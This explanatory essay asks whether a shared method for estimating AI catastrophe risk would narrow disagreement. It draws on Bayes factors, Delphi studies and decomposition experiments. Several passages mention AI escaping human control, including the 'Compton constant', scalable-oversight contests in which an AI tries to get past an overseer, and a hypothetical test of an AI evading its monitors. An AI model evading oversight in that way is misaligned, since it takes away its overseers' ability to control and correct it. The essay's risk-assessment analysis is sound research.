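# Does a shared method for estimating AI catastrophe risk narrow disagreement or move it into the inputs?

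## What a shared method would fix and what it would leave open

An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a probability that AI will cause very large-scale harm, from a mass-casualty attack aided by an AI system to human extinction. Researchers, company executives and policy advisers have published such estimates, which differ widely. Some people want everyone to use a *shared method*, meaning one agreed procedure for estimating a risk. An *assessor* is any person, team, laboratory or state that produces an estimate. Supporters and critics disagree about whether a shared method would bring assessors' estimates closer together or only show more exactly where they differ.

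A limit on AI catastrophe risk is hard to enforce when the parties estimate the risk differently. Suppose two governments agree to tolerate at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years. The first government's analysts put the chance at 20%, which is 200 times the limit, and want development stopped. The second government's analysts put it at 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, and see no reason to stop it. The governments cannot act on the limit they agreed to, because one estimate is a thousand times the other.

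Real people are at least this far apart. In *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 debate on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, former White House adviser Dean Ball put the chance of AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. His opponent Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and AI researcher who heads the Future of Life Institute, put the chance of losing control at over 90%. The ratio of about 9,000 needs some discounting, because Ball later wrote that he had made up his figure on the spot, as he considers the concept unserious. The two men were also answering somewhat different questions. The host asked Ball about ten years without added regulation, whereas Tegmark gave no date and assumed that companies could legally launch superintelligence (AI that far outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks) without prior approval.

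The general press has since reported such figures. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on aligning AI systems with human values at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%.

### Probability, odds and evidence

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. The first government's 20% therefore means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.02% means odds of 1 to 4,999. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 20% and 2% are one order of magnitude apart, while 20% and 0.02% are three apart.

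A *prior* is the probability an assessor gives a claim before counting a particular body of evidence. Say the second government, whose prior is 0.02%, is about to see the results of a new test in which an AI system tried to evade its human monitors. The *Bayes factor* of the result is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this factor gives the updated odds. If the result is ten times more probable in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not, the second government's odds rise from 1:4,999 to 10:4,999, or about 0.2%.

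That government would need evidence with a Bayes factor of about 1,250 to reach 20%. Dean Ball would need a factor of about 90,000 to reach Tegmark's 90%, assuming the two were answering the same question.

### The layers of an estimate

A single percentage for AI catastrophe risk depends on five things: the event and its time horizon, the model structure, the inputs, the evidence, and the rule for combining several assessors' answers. Assessors can differ on any of them.

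A shared method would first have to specify the event, since a probability means little until people know what it refers to. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard safety-engineering definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. For AI, the scenarios vary enormously in size. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), two state laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks, which begin at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Hubinger was talking about extinction. One person could consistently give an event at the legal threshold a high probability and extinction a tiny one.

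The time horizon matters just as much. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) works through a simple case in which people must repeatedly keep control of a very capable AI and a single failure is permanent. If each attempt fails with probability p, and attempts come at intervals of length τ, the chance of still being in control after time t is (1 − p)^(t/τ). With p at 10% and one attempt a year, that chance drops below half during the seventh year, and after ten years the chance of having lost control is about 65%. So an assessor who reports "10%" and another who reports "65%" may hold the same view, with the first giving the risk per attempt and the second the risk per decade.

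*Model structure* means the steps or factors into which an assessor breaks the risk, and the way they combine. The habit comes from nuclear engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace it to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose analysts broke a reactor disaster into smaller failures, gave each a probability and worked out the total. An equally simple chain for AI might have three steps:

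1. Within ten years, someone builds a system far more capable than people.
2. Given that, the system pursues aims its makers did not intend.
3. Given both, people fail to contain it.

The estimate is the product of the three probabilities. Another assessor might prefer a structure with several independent routes to disaster, any one of which is enough. This choice can change the estimate greatly. If a disaster needs two steps, and the first has a 10% chance and the second has a 10% chance once the first has happened, the total is 1%. If either of two independent 10% routes is enough, the total is 19%. Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, compare two leading candidates for structuring estimates of AI risk. One estimates harm scenario by scenario, and the other uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that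 feed into it. Jackson and colleagues don't settle which to use.

*Inputs* are the numbers an assessor puts into the structure. Suppose our two governments settle on the three-step chain. The first enters 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 20%. The second enters 0.2, 0.05 and 0.02, which multiply to 0.02%. They now share an event, a deadline and a structure, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 1,000. That gap is the product of a factor of 4 on the first step, 10 on the second and 25 on the third, none of which looks outlandish by itself.

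Published models have the same weakness. Anterola and colleagues calculate the expected yearly harm from each type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the harm per success. They describe all their parameter values as priors that they set themselves for illustration.

The evidence layer covers which facts may change an input, and by how much. One example is the harm that cybercrime does each year without AI. Anterola and colleagues cite a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion, which combines victim surveys with security spending and has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also cite the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. They reasonably treat the FBI figure as a lower bound, but a method that required everyone to use reported losses would give them a baseline about thirty times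 smaller.

The last step is to choose a rule for combining answers. The ordinary average of 20% and 0.02% is about 10%. Their geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 0.6%. Either rule gives the two governments a single official figure, but both may still believe what they did before.

The phrase "shared method" can therefore describe very different schemes. A thin version fixes only the event, the horizon and the model structure, and each assessor supplies the rest. Our two governments could have followed such a method exactly and still reported 20% and 0.02%. A complete version fixes all five layers, including *prescribed inputs*, which are values everyone must use whatever they believe, so anyone who does the arithmetic correctly gets the same answer. Most actual proposals fall in between, and it is often hard to tell how many layers they are meant to fix.

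### Who has asked for a common calculation

Tegmark made the best-known request. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which he wrote with three MIT students in 2025, proposed the name "Compton constant" for the probability that a superintelligent AI escapes human control. The name refers to the physicist Arthur Compton. In a story the paper calls apocryphal, Compton supported the first nuclear test, in July 1945, after he and his colleagues had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere below 3 in 100,000. Accounts of that figure differ by a factor of about ninety, since PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* gives it as slightly less than one in three million.

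Engels and colleagues argue partly from other industries. They note that American regulators hold aircraft to fewer than one fatality per 100,000 hours and nuclear reactors to less than one case of core damage per 10,000 years of operation, while the guarantees offered for controlling advanced AI have mostly been qualitative. They also cite disagreement among experts. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has treated loss of control as the default outcome, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has put the probability at 10% to 20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun has called it negligible. Compton's estimate affected a decision, and Engels and colleagues think a better estimate for AI would too.

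Tegmark wants AI companies to estimate the risk themselves. "They have to calculate the percentage," he said, adding that a company's good feeling about its system was not enough. According to PC Gamer, he also believes that several companies need to agree on a standard approach and do the calculation, which would create the political pressure for companies to comply. In the podcast debate, he proposed a narrower first legal requirement, that a company make "a good quantitative case" before launch that its system will not overthrow the US government. Dean Ball opposed a system of government approval but was much friendlier to shared measurement. He thought that if enough credible people backed a concrete test with an acceptable pass mark, the laboratories would probably run it without a law.

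Nobody can yet calculate the Compton constant from the team's results. The team staged four simplified contests between an overseer and an AI trying to get past it. Their conclusion gives figures for only one capability gap, where the overseer's estimated success rate ranged from 9.4% to 51.7%, depending on the contest. In the debate, Tegmark quoted a 92% failure rate for the team's most optimistic scenario. That does not fit this range, but he may have had a wider gap in mind, since success falls as the AI gets stronger. Engels and colleagues want to run the framework in more realistic settings before anyone uses it to estimate the real risk. Until then, the procedure leaves open the large question of which contest best resembles the problem people will face.

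As of October 2026, no intergovernmental body or AI laboratory is known to have proposed or adopted a common numerical estimate of catastrophe risk. Jackson and colleagues find that the EU AI Act, SB 53 and the voluntary commitments AI developers made at the 2024 Seoul summit set out duties to assess risk but leave the method mostly unspecified. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which spells out duties under the Act, calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and Jackson and colleagues see no consensus on what the state of the art is. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the code also lets developers report risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, in numbers or in words.

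International scientific work has so far only identified the gap. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a research topic. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the larger companies have published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approach, but these sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and genuinely independent audits. The institute is Tegmark's organisation and campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not a neutral judge, but its complaint is similar to what Anterola and colleagues found when they compared the companies' thresholds.

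The more detailed proposals come from researchers and aim for less than a single agreed probability. Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which regulators require developers to model risk scenarios, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a tolerance level set in advance. They leave policymakers to decide who does the modelling and which international bodies set the norms. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold and a shared measurement procedure, but any company could still adopt a stricter limit. They made an illustrative calculation for cyberattacks but judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. For AI that automates AI research, they switched from expected harm to the observed speed of AI progress.

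Supporters of a shared method expect the range of estimates to shrink once assumptions are explicit. Assessors who have to write down the event, the steps and the inputs will find that some of their disagreement came from answering different questions or from mistakes, and they can then use evidence to narrow the rest.

Critics reply that the most influential inputs concern unprecedented events, so assessors have to estimate them from priors that other assessors reject. These critics conclude that a shared method moves the dispute into the input values and leaves the final estimates orders of magnitude apart.

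## What counts as narrowing and what counts as relocation

Testing whether a shared method has brought estimates closer together requires measuring how far apart they were before and after. There are several sensible ways to do this, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same numbers.

### Four measures of agreement

The simplest measure of disagreement is the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest. It suits quantities that people can only guess at, because such guesses tend to differ by multiples. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, describes experiments at the RAND Corporation in which students answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Answers to a single question often differed by a factor of 10,000. They followed a log-normal distribution, meaning that their logarithms formed a bell curve. *Social Influence and the Collective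 Dynamics of Opinion Formation* tested answers to 32 questions for a log-normal distribution and could not rule it out for 84% of the questions.

The ratio depends only on the two most extreme estimates, so one outlier can keep it high even if everyone else comes to agree. It also understates disagreement when estimates are near 100%. Estimates of 90% and 99% have a ratio of only 1.1, but they imply a 10% and a 1% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

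The standard deviation of the log-odds is less prone to both problems. Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, so in base ten, odds of 1 to 99 give about −2 and odds of 1 to 9,999 give about −4. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of the assessors' estimates from their average. Suppose ten assessors start evenly spaced on the log-odds scale between 0.01% and 1%, and then the middle eight all move to 0.1%. The ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest is still 100, but the standard deviation has fallen by about 30%. On the same scale, 90% and 99% are as far apart as 10% and 1%.

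Assessors who estimate several risks agree on ranking if they put the risks in the same order, even if their estimates differ in size. One assessor might give 5% to an AI-aided pandemic, 1% to a cyber catastrophe and 0.1% to loss of control. Another whose figures are all a hundred times lower agrees with that ranking, which could be enough to decide what to work on first.

Verdict agreement means that all assessors place a risk on the same side of a limit, which may be enough for a decision. Some research fields do not require unanimity. *Towards a definition of refractory neuropathic pain for epidemiological research* reports that some studies of expert consensus require agreement from only 51% of participants, which allows nearly half the panel to be opposed, while others require between 60% and 80%.

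The measures of disagreement conflict even in a simple case. Suppose two assessors start at 1% and 0.01%, then raise their estimates to 10% and 0.1%, and the agreed limit is 0.05%. The gap between them grows from 0.99 to 9.9 percentage points, the ratio stays at 100 to 1, and both estimates now exceed the limit, where only one did before.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of highest to lowest | 100 | 100 |
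| Standard deviation of log-odds | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Gap in percentage points | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| Verdict on a 0.05% limit | Split | Both above |

Observers could truthfully report that the disagreement held steady, grew tenfold, or ended. Estimates can also move closer together without settling whether the risk exceeds a given limit. If two governments' estimates move from 20% and 0.02% to 0.4% and 0.05%, the ratio between them drops from 1,000 to 8, but they remain on opposite sides of a limit of one in a thousand.

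For rare catastrophes, the gap in percentage points is the least useful of these figures because it depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. An assessor could lower their estimate from 0.01% to 0.0001%, a hundredfold drop, and barely change the gap.

### What happens to a gap when assessors break a risk into steps

The factor of 1,000 between the two governments was the product of their gaps on three steps, and the same holds for any chain of steps. Let assessor A's probabilities for the steps be a₁, a₂ and so on, and let B's be b₁, b₂ and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

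log(A/B) = log(a₁/b₁) + log(a₂/b₂) + … + log(aₙ/bₙ)

Call the logarithm of the ratio between two estimates the *log gap*. The log gap on the final estimate is exactly the sum of the log gaps on the steps. Here is an invented example in base ten:

| | A | B | Ratio | Log gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Step 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 10 | 1 |
| Step 3 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Final estimate | 2% | 0.02% | 100 | 2 |

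A and B now know that they agree on the first step and that the other two steps contribute equally to their disagreement. That is useful, but if each already believed their final figure, splitting it into steps could not have changed it.

*Relocation* occurs when the shared method shows which inputs the assessors differ on but leaves their final estimates about as far apart as before. We can measure the remaining disagreement by taking the logarithm of the ratio between the estimates after using the method and dividing it by the same logarithm from before. A result of 1 means complete relocation. If the ratio falls from 100 to 10, the result is a half, so half of the disagreement on this scale has gone.

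The comparison has to involve the same assessors answering the same question, because a group can appear to converge when dissenters leave. *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* describes a survey in which two participants who disagreed with one of the statements skipped the second round. Their absence made the group look more united on that statement than it was.

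Suppose the method's rules require A and B to use 0.03 for step 3. A's estimate drops to 0.6%, B's rises to 0.06%, and the ratio falls from 100 to 10. Both have learned nothing new about step 3, and in private A would still say 0.1 and B would still say 0.01.

With a limit of 0.1%, A and B also remain on opposite sides. Prescribing the value for step 2 as well would give them the same estimate, but it could fall on either side of the limit. A value of 0.1 gives 0.15%, which is too high, while 0.05 gives 0.075%, which is acceptable. Both values lie between what A and B believe, so whoever chooses the value decides whether the risk is acceptable.

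Prescribing an input can even widen the spread, because log gaps can be positive or negative and so can cancel. If the two assessors swapped values for step 3, A's estimate would be 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 and B's would be 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.1. Both equal 0.2%, so the final figures alone would not show the disagreement. If the rules then fixed step 3 at 0.03, the estimates would become 0.6% and 0.06%.

The identity holds only for products. When a model has several independent routes to disaster, people who agree on the most likely route can reach similar totals despite disagreeing about the others. If A and B both give one route 10%, but A gives a second route 1% and B gives it 0.01%, their totals are 10.9% and 10.0%, even though they differ by a factor of 100 on the second route.

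### Four routes to a smaller spread

Estimates can come together for quite different reasons, and the size of the change reveals nothing about which reason was at work.

The first is *correction*, which removes a misunderstanding or an error in arithmetic. For instance, converting a 10% yearly risk and a 65% ten-year risk to the same period removes nearly the whole gap between them. Splitting a risk into steps can also reveal errors, since an assessor may find that the product of the steps is far from their original overall estimate. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, recommend similar consistency checks, such as also asking for the probability that an event will not happen and seeing whether the two numbers add up to one. In an experiment they cite, most untrained people passed that test with two possible outcomes, but as the number of outcomes grew, more of them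 gave probabilities that added up to more than one. Rowe and Wright recommend showing people their inconsistencies and letting them resolve these, though they regard the general value of splitting up a probability as unresolved.

Correction can just as easily uncover a disagreement. Two assessors who both say "10%" seem to agree, but they don't if one means per year and the other per decade. Rowe and Wright cite a 1940 survey in which 96% of people said they believed in freedom of speech, but only 22% still said yes when asked whether this extended to letting radicals hold meetings and express their views to the community. Correction should count as progress whether the spread narrows or widens, because afterwards people are at least answering the same question.

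*Evidence* is the route supporters of a shared method most hope for, and its effect on the spread depends on who already had it. If the first government's 20% already includes the test result with a Bayes factor of ten and the second government has not seen it, sharing it cuts the ratio of their estimates from 1,000 to 100. If neither has seen it, both multiply their odds by ten and end up at about 71% and 0.2%. The ratio falls to about 360, but their log-odds are exactly as far apart as before.

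That second result holds whenever assessors learn the same new fact and agree on its Bayes factor. Each adds the same amount to their log-odds, so the gap between them does not change. In the earlier table, which is close to such a case, a Bayes factor of 11 takes 1% to 10% and 0.01% to about 0.11%. Both assessors have learned something important, which is surely progress, but the standard deviation of their log-odds is the same as before. It can fall only if evidence moves one assessor's log-odds further than the other's.

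*Convention* covers prescribed inputs, like the 0.03 above, and rules for combining answers. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) describes one such rule, used in the probabilistic Delphi method. Each expert gives a range of plausible values and three points on a probability distribution, explains these answers, and revises them over two or three rounds. The organisers then fit a curve to each expert's last answers and usually take the equally weighted average of the curves as the "consensus" prior. The experts need not agree with it or with each other. A convention adds no knowledge of the risk, but it can still be useful because it lets different teams compare results and lets an authority reach a decision.

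In *conformity*, people move toward the group without a new reason. This can be hard to identify because other people's opinions can themselves be a reason. If nine competent colleagues independently arrive at a figure far from mine, I should probably wonder what I have missed. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they have seen each other's answers, because they may be copying too. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes how people who see others' estimates usually shift toward the more common values. If the group began with a bias, the answers then cluster more tightly around the wrong value, which gives an impression of agreement.

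A range of estimates that narrows through conformity should not count as progress. It may be worse than a wide range, because a reader will take its narrowness as a sign of knowledge.

### Whether convergence brings accuracy

Researchers have studied this question for decades using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again. Dalkey and Helmer's *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963) describes the method's purpose as obtaining the "most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. That phrase combines two goals, reliability and consensus, which later research had to separate.

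In an exercise described in heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from 100 to about 2. Nobody ever learned the right answer, so the experts may have converged because their estimates improved or only because they were being polite.

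Dalkey's later experiments used almanac questions because their answers are known. In 1968, groups of 11 to 30 students gave estimates, saw their group's median and quartiles (the values that mark off the middle half of the answers), and estimated again. The second estimates were closer together. The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions and less accurate on 51, and it did not change on 80. Dalkey judged the gain in accuracy "not commensurate with the reduction in spread".

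He traced the problem to two influences on people who changed their answers. They moved toward the truth, but much more strongly toward the median. Movement toward the median alone cannot improve the median, since it would stay the same even if everyone adopted it. Some improvement came because people who kept their first answers tended to have been more accurate, so when the others moved toward the middle, the group's average moved toward the more accurate answers.

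In one of Dalkey's comparisons, face-to-face discussion produced more agreement and less accuracy. Small groups that talked reached a consensus on 19 of 20 questions, but the median answer of a group that used questionnaires was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20. Dalkey notes that this difference isn't statistically significant by itself, though other experiments had results in the same direction.

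Studies of convergence can seem to contradict each other because convergence can reduce individuals' errors without making the group's average more accurate. For any set of estimates, the average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of the group's average plus the variance, which is the average squared distance from that average. Suppose the true value is 10 and two people guess 4 and 12. Their squared errors are 36 and 4, which average 20. The group's average is 8, with a squared error of 4, and the variance is 16. If both people now move to 8, the average individual squared error drops from 20 to 4, but the squared error of the group's average stays at 4.

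*The Crowd Classification Problem* (2021) concludes that moving toward the average must reduce individual error but may not reduce the group's error. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a well-known 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues to show that social influence can suppress diversity without improving accuracy, whereas *The Crowd Classification Problem* points to a published reply which found that individuals in that experiment did benefit. Both can be right, because the first claim is about the group's accuracy and the second is about individuals' accuracy. For an official estimate of AI risk, the group's error is the one that matters.

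On that measure, Delphi's record is fairly good. Rowe and Wright compared its final averages with those of people who had not interacted, or with the panel's own first-round averages. Delphi did better in 12 studies and worse in two, with two ties. Only five of the 12 reported statistically significant gains, and the other seven gave qualified support. It is also unclear how much the feedback contributed. In some experiments, people who received feedback did no better, or did worse, than a control group that answered again without seeing anyone else's estimates.

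The feedback people see between rounds seems to matter a lot. In their own experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some participants the group's average, some the other members' reasons without the average, and some nothing. Participants who saw reasons changed their forecasts less, but their changes tended to be toward the truth. The others changed more, with no particular tendency toward the truth. Dalkey had found no benefit from circulating reasons, perhaps because his participants also saw the median and could simply follow it.

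*Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction between opinion change in general and change for the better. In the experiment, group size affected how often people changed their forecasts but not how much the forecasts improved.

Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, concluded that nobody should use Delphi until experiments had established its principles, and *Delphi Critique* accuses the method of producing "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". That verdict looks too severe given the experiments Rowe and Wright collected, but part of the criticism still holds. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, found that pressure toward consensus persists even when panellists are anonymous. For instance, a confident panellist may seem to have high status whether or not the confidence reflects expertise.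 *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* also warns that extra rounds may frustrate participants into agreeing just to end the process.

There is also no general rule about which groups gain from talking. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. Groups did better with a few highly influential members when the first estimates had a long tail of extreme values, and with evenly spread influence when the estimates formed a bell curve. *The Crowd Classification Problem* concludes that groups that must decide by voting are most accurate when members judge independently. This is a reason for caution about verdict agreement, because a panel that talks until everyone votes the same way on a limit may have made its vote less reliable.

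Most of this research used questions whose answers can be looked up, and an AI catastrophe estimate is a harder case. Rowe and Wright cite one study in which Delphi rounds improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. In another, panels became more accurate over the rounds on questions in their own field and less accurate on questions outside it. An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is a forecast of whether a catastrophe will happen, and nobody has experience of one. If a panel of AI experts converged over several rounds, the convergence alone would be weak evidence that they had moved closer to the truth. It would be stronger evidence if the experts could name the fact or mistake that changed each estimate. Rowe and Wright consider it a mistake to run more rounds to force a consensus when panellists have fundamental reasons for their different forecasts.

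## The argument that explicit assumptions narrow the range

The supporters' argument that explicit assumptions will bring estimates together has four premises:

1. Part of today's spread is spurious, because people answer different questions or answer in different formats.
2. Smaller questions are easier to judge than one large one.
3. People can check and correct an assumption once they can see it.
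4. Corrected assumptions bring the final estimates together.

There is good evidence for parts of the first two. The last two rest more on argument, and the fourth needs an extra assumption.

### Different questions and different formats

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger describes a tournament that his organisation, the Forecasting Research Institute, ran in 2022. Experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population within five years at 20%. Anyone who compared one expert's answer to the first question with another's answer to the second could mistake the difference between the questions for a threefold disagreement. Specifying the event removes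 that kind of gap.

Differences in format are harder to interpret. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. Bridget Williams and the institute explain that these respondents came largely from the UK and the US and answered a subset of the tournament's questions. The graduates' median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

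In a follow-up survey, the institute asked respondents from the same sample about these risks in a different way. They first read ten examples of probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning at some point in one's life, and 1 in 10 million for a random newborn becoming US president. They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

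The first median was 5%, or 1 in 20, so it fell by a factor of 750,000. This difference within one sample is far larger than the gap between Dean Ball's and Max Tegmark's estimates.

However, the follow-up introduced a new format and a list of examples at the same time, and some of the examples were very rare events. A person who has just read about a 1-in-10-million chance may take it as a hint about the size of answer the researchers expect, and the median was close to that example. A cleaner test would show everyone the same ten examples and vary only the format.

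Percentages probably distort answers too. People mostly see them in forecasts of elections and rain, where the numbers run from 1 to 99. Someone who considers extinction possible but extremely unlikely may write 1% because it is the smallest number that comes to mind. This would fit the results of a survey by Rethink Priorities (2024), which asked Americans how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, though the median was about 15%.

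A common format would choose which answer these respondents give, not correct an error. Converting a yearly risk into a ten-year risk can correct an error because both numbers can express the same belief, but no such conversion turns 5% into 1 in 15 million. These respondents would answer 5% if they had to use percentages, and 1 in 15 million if they had to use the 1-in-X form with the same examples. Whoever wrote the questionnaire would therefore decide whether the estimate met a limit of one in a thousand, since 5% is 50 times above that limit and 1 in 15 million is 15,000 times below it.

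The experiment is also weaker evidence about today's spread than its huge effect suggests. A common format can narrow disagreement only among assessors who currently use different formats, and Ball's 0.01% and Tegmark's 90% were both already percentages. The respondents were members of the public, many of whom had probably never considered the question. Experts with settled views would presumably shift less, but a survey of the public can't measure how much less.

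Supporters can reply that a good method would ask in both formats, show people the contradiction and let them resolve it, as Rowe and Wright recommend for other inconsistencies. It could also offer a comparison that doesn't depend on the format. If species last a million years on average, a typical species has about a 1 in 13,000 chance of dying out between 2022 and 2100. A respondent who thinks humanity is no safer than that has a reason to reject 1 in 15 million, which is over a thousand times lower. This would correct the lowest estimates but leave open everything from 1 in 13,000 to 5% and beyond.

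People's views about relative risk may be steadier than their estimates of absolute probabilities. The median for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, even though both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million. A method that asks people to compare risks might therefore get more stable answers.

### Whether smaller questions are easier

Hardly anyone has a reliable intuition about the chance of an AI catastrophe, but people may know something useful about each step that leads to one. Psychologists call estimating the parts separately and then combining the estimates *decomposition*. They have tested it mostly on quantities whose true values they could look up.

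In a 1975 experiment, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon divided 151 people at random into two groups (*The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*). One group estimated quantities directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid film Americans had used in 1970. The other answered the same questions after the researchers had broken them into parts. The second group gave more accurate estimates, especially on subjects that people knew little about.

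A 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic used 16 similar problems. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, reanalyzed its results to see when decomposition worked. They measured error as the factor by which an estimate was too high or too low. On six problems with very large answers and wide disagreement, such as the amount of mail that post offices handled, direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99 and decomposed estimates by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers and closer agreement, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates were better, with an error factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for decomposed estimates.

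MacGregor and Armstrong then ran their own experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. They randomly assigned each person to direct or decomposed estimation and used ten problems whose correct answers came from almanacs and fact books. The table gives the results for six of the problems. Its last two columns show how much people's answers varied, measured as the ratio of the upper quartile to the lower quartile.

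| Problem | Error, direct | Error, decomposed | Spread, direct | Spread, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| World wheat harvest | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |
| Athletic shoes made | 20 | 16 | 100 | 12 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
| US bank failures | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 138 |

Decomposition reduced the error on five of the six problems with answers in the millions or billions, though only three of the improvements were statistically significant individually. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain as roughly 20-fold, but they calculated this by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a smaller but still large median improvement of about fourfold.

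On three of the four problems with small answers, decomposition made the estimates worse. The clearest failure was the question about Argentine immigrants. Its parts included the US population, which people typically misjudged by a factor of nearly two, and people disagreed about the parts as much as they had about the whole. Errors in the same direction also compound, so if two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that decompositions that multiply their parts are especially sensitive to such correlated errors. An assessor who is generally gloomy about technology could easily overestimate the risk at every step of an AI risk model.

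The spread of the middle half of the answers narrowed on five problems and widened on the other five. One of the wider spreads, for the number of car accidents, may be a misprint, because it is too wide to fit the published average error.

The estimates for athletic shoes show that a range can narrow without becoming more accurate. The middle half of the direct answers ran from 1 million to 100 million pairs a year, which included the true figure of 23.4 million. The middle half of the decomposed answers ran from about 56 million to 690 million. The decomposed answers were closer together in relative terms, but at least three quarters of them were too high.

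Nobody can run the same comparison for AI catastrophe, because the true answer can't be looked up. An assessor would have no direct way of telling whether a breakdown was like the one for wheat or the one for immigrants. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a check that doesn't need the true answer. A group of people estimates both the whole and the parts, and the breakdown is used only if they disagree less about the parts and the recombined total than about the whole estimated directly. Designers of a shared method could run this check before requiring everyone to use a particular breakdown, though the shoe example shows that a breakdown could pass part of the check and still mislead.

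Another difficulty is that these experiments concerned quantities, whereas an AI risk model mostly multiplies probabilities. MacGregor and Armstrong thought decomposition helped because it spared people from thinking about extreme numbers, and they mention tiny probabilities as another kind. That suggests decomposition might help most where the final risk is very small, but they did not test this.

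*Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities (1996)* reports two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions both directly and by way of conditional probabilities (the probability of one thing given another). The estimates built from conditional probabilities were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the questionnaire. Part of the benefit came from making the answers less extreme, because the calculation takes a weighted average over different cases. A chain of steps multiplies probabilities instead, so each added step can only lower the total, and some critics argue that long chains push estimates too low.

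Writing assumptions down is also not enough by itself. Lichtenstein and MacGregor (1984), in *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems*, gave college students probability problems that people usually get wrong because they ignore how common something is to begin with. Students who listed the relevant factors did no better than students without help. Those who worked through a set procedure did much better on the first problem, but no better than the unaided group on a second problem without the procedure. A tutorial worked best, but only 42% of its students came within 0.10 of the correct probability on the first problem and 31% on the second. If AI assessors resemble these students, only listing their assumptions may achieve little, and training could matter as much as the form they fill in.

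*On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* argues that dogmatically breaking a question into parts, at the expense of conceptual simplicity, can lead to worse inferences than unaided judgment. This objection applies directly to a shared set of estimation steps. For instance, an assessor who thinks about AI risk in terms of competition between states may have no clear view on the probability that a single system pursues unintended aims, and will guess if forced to enter a number.

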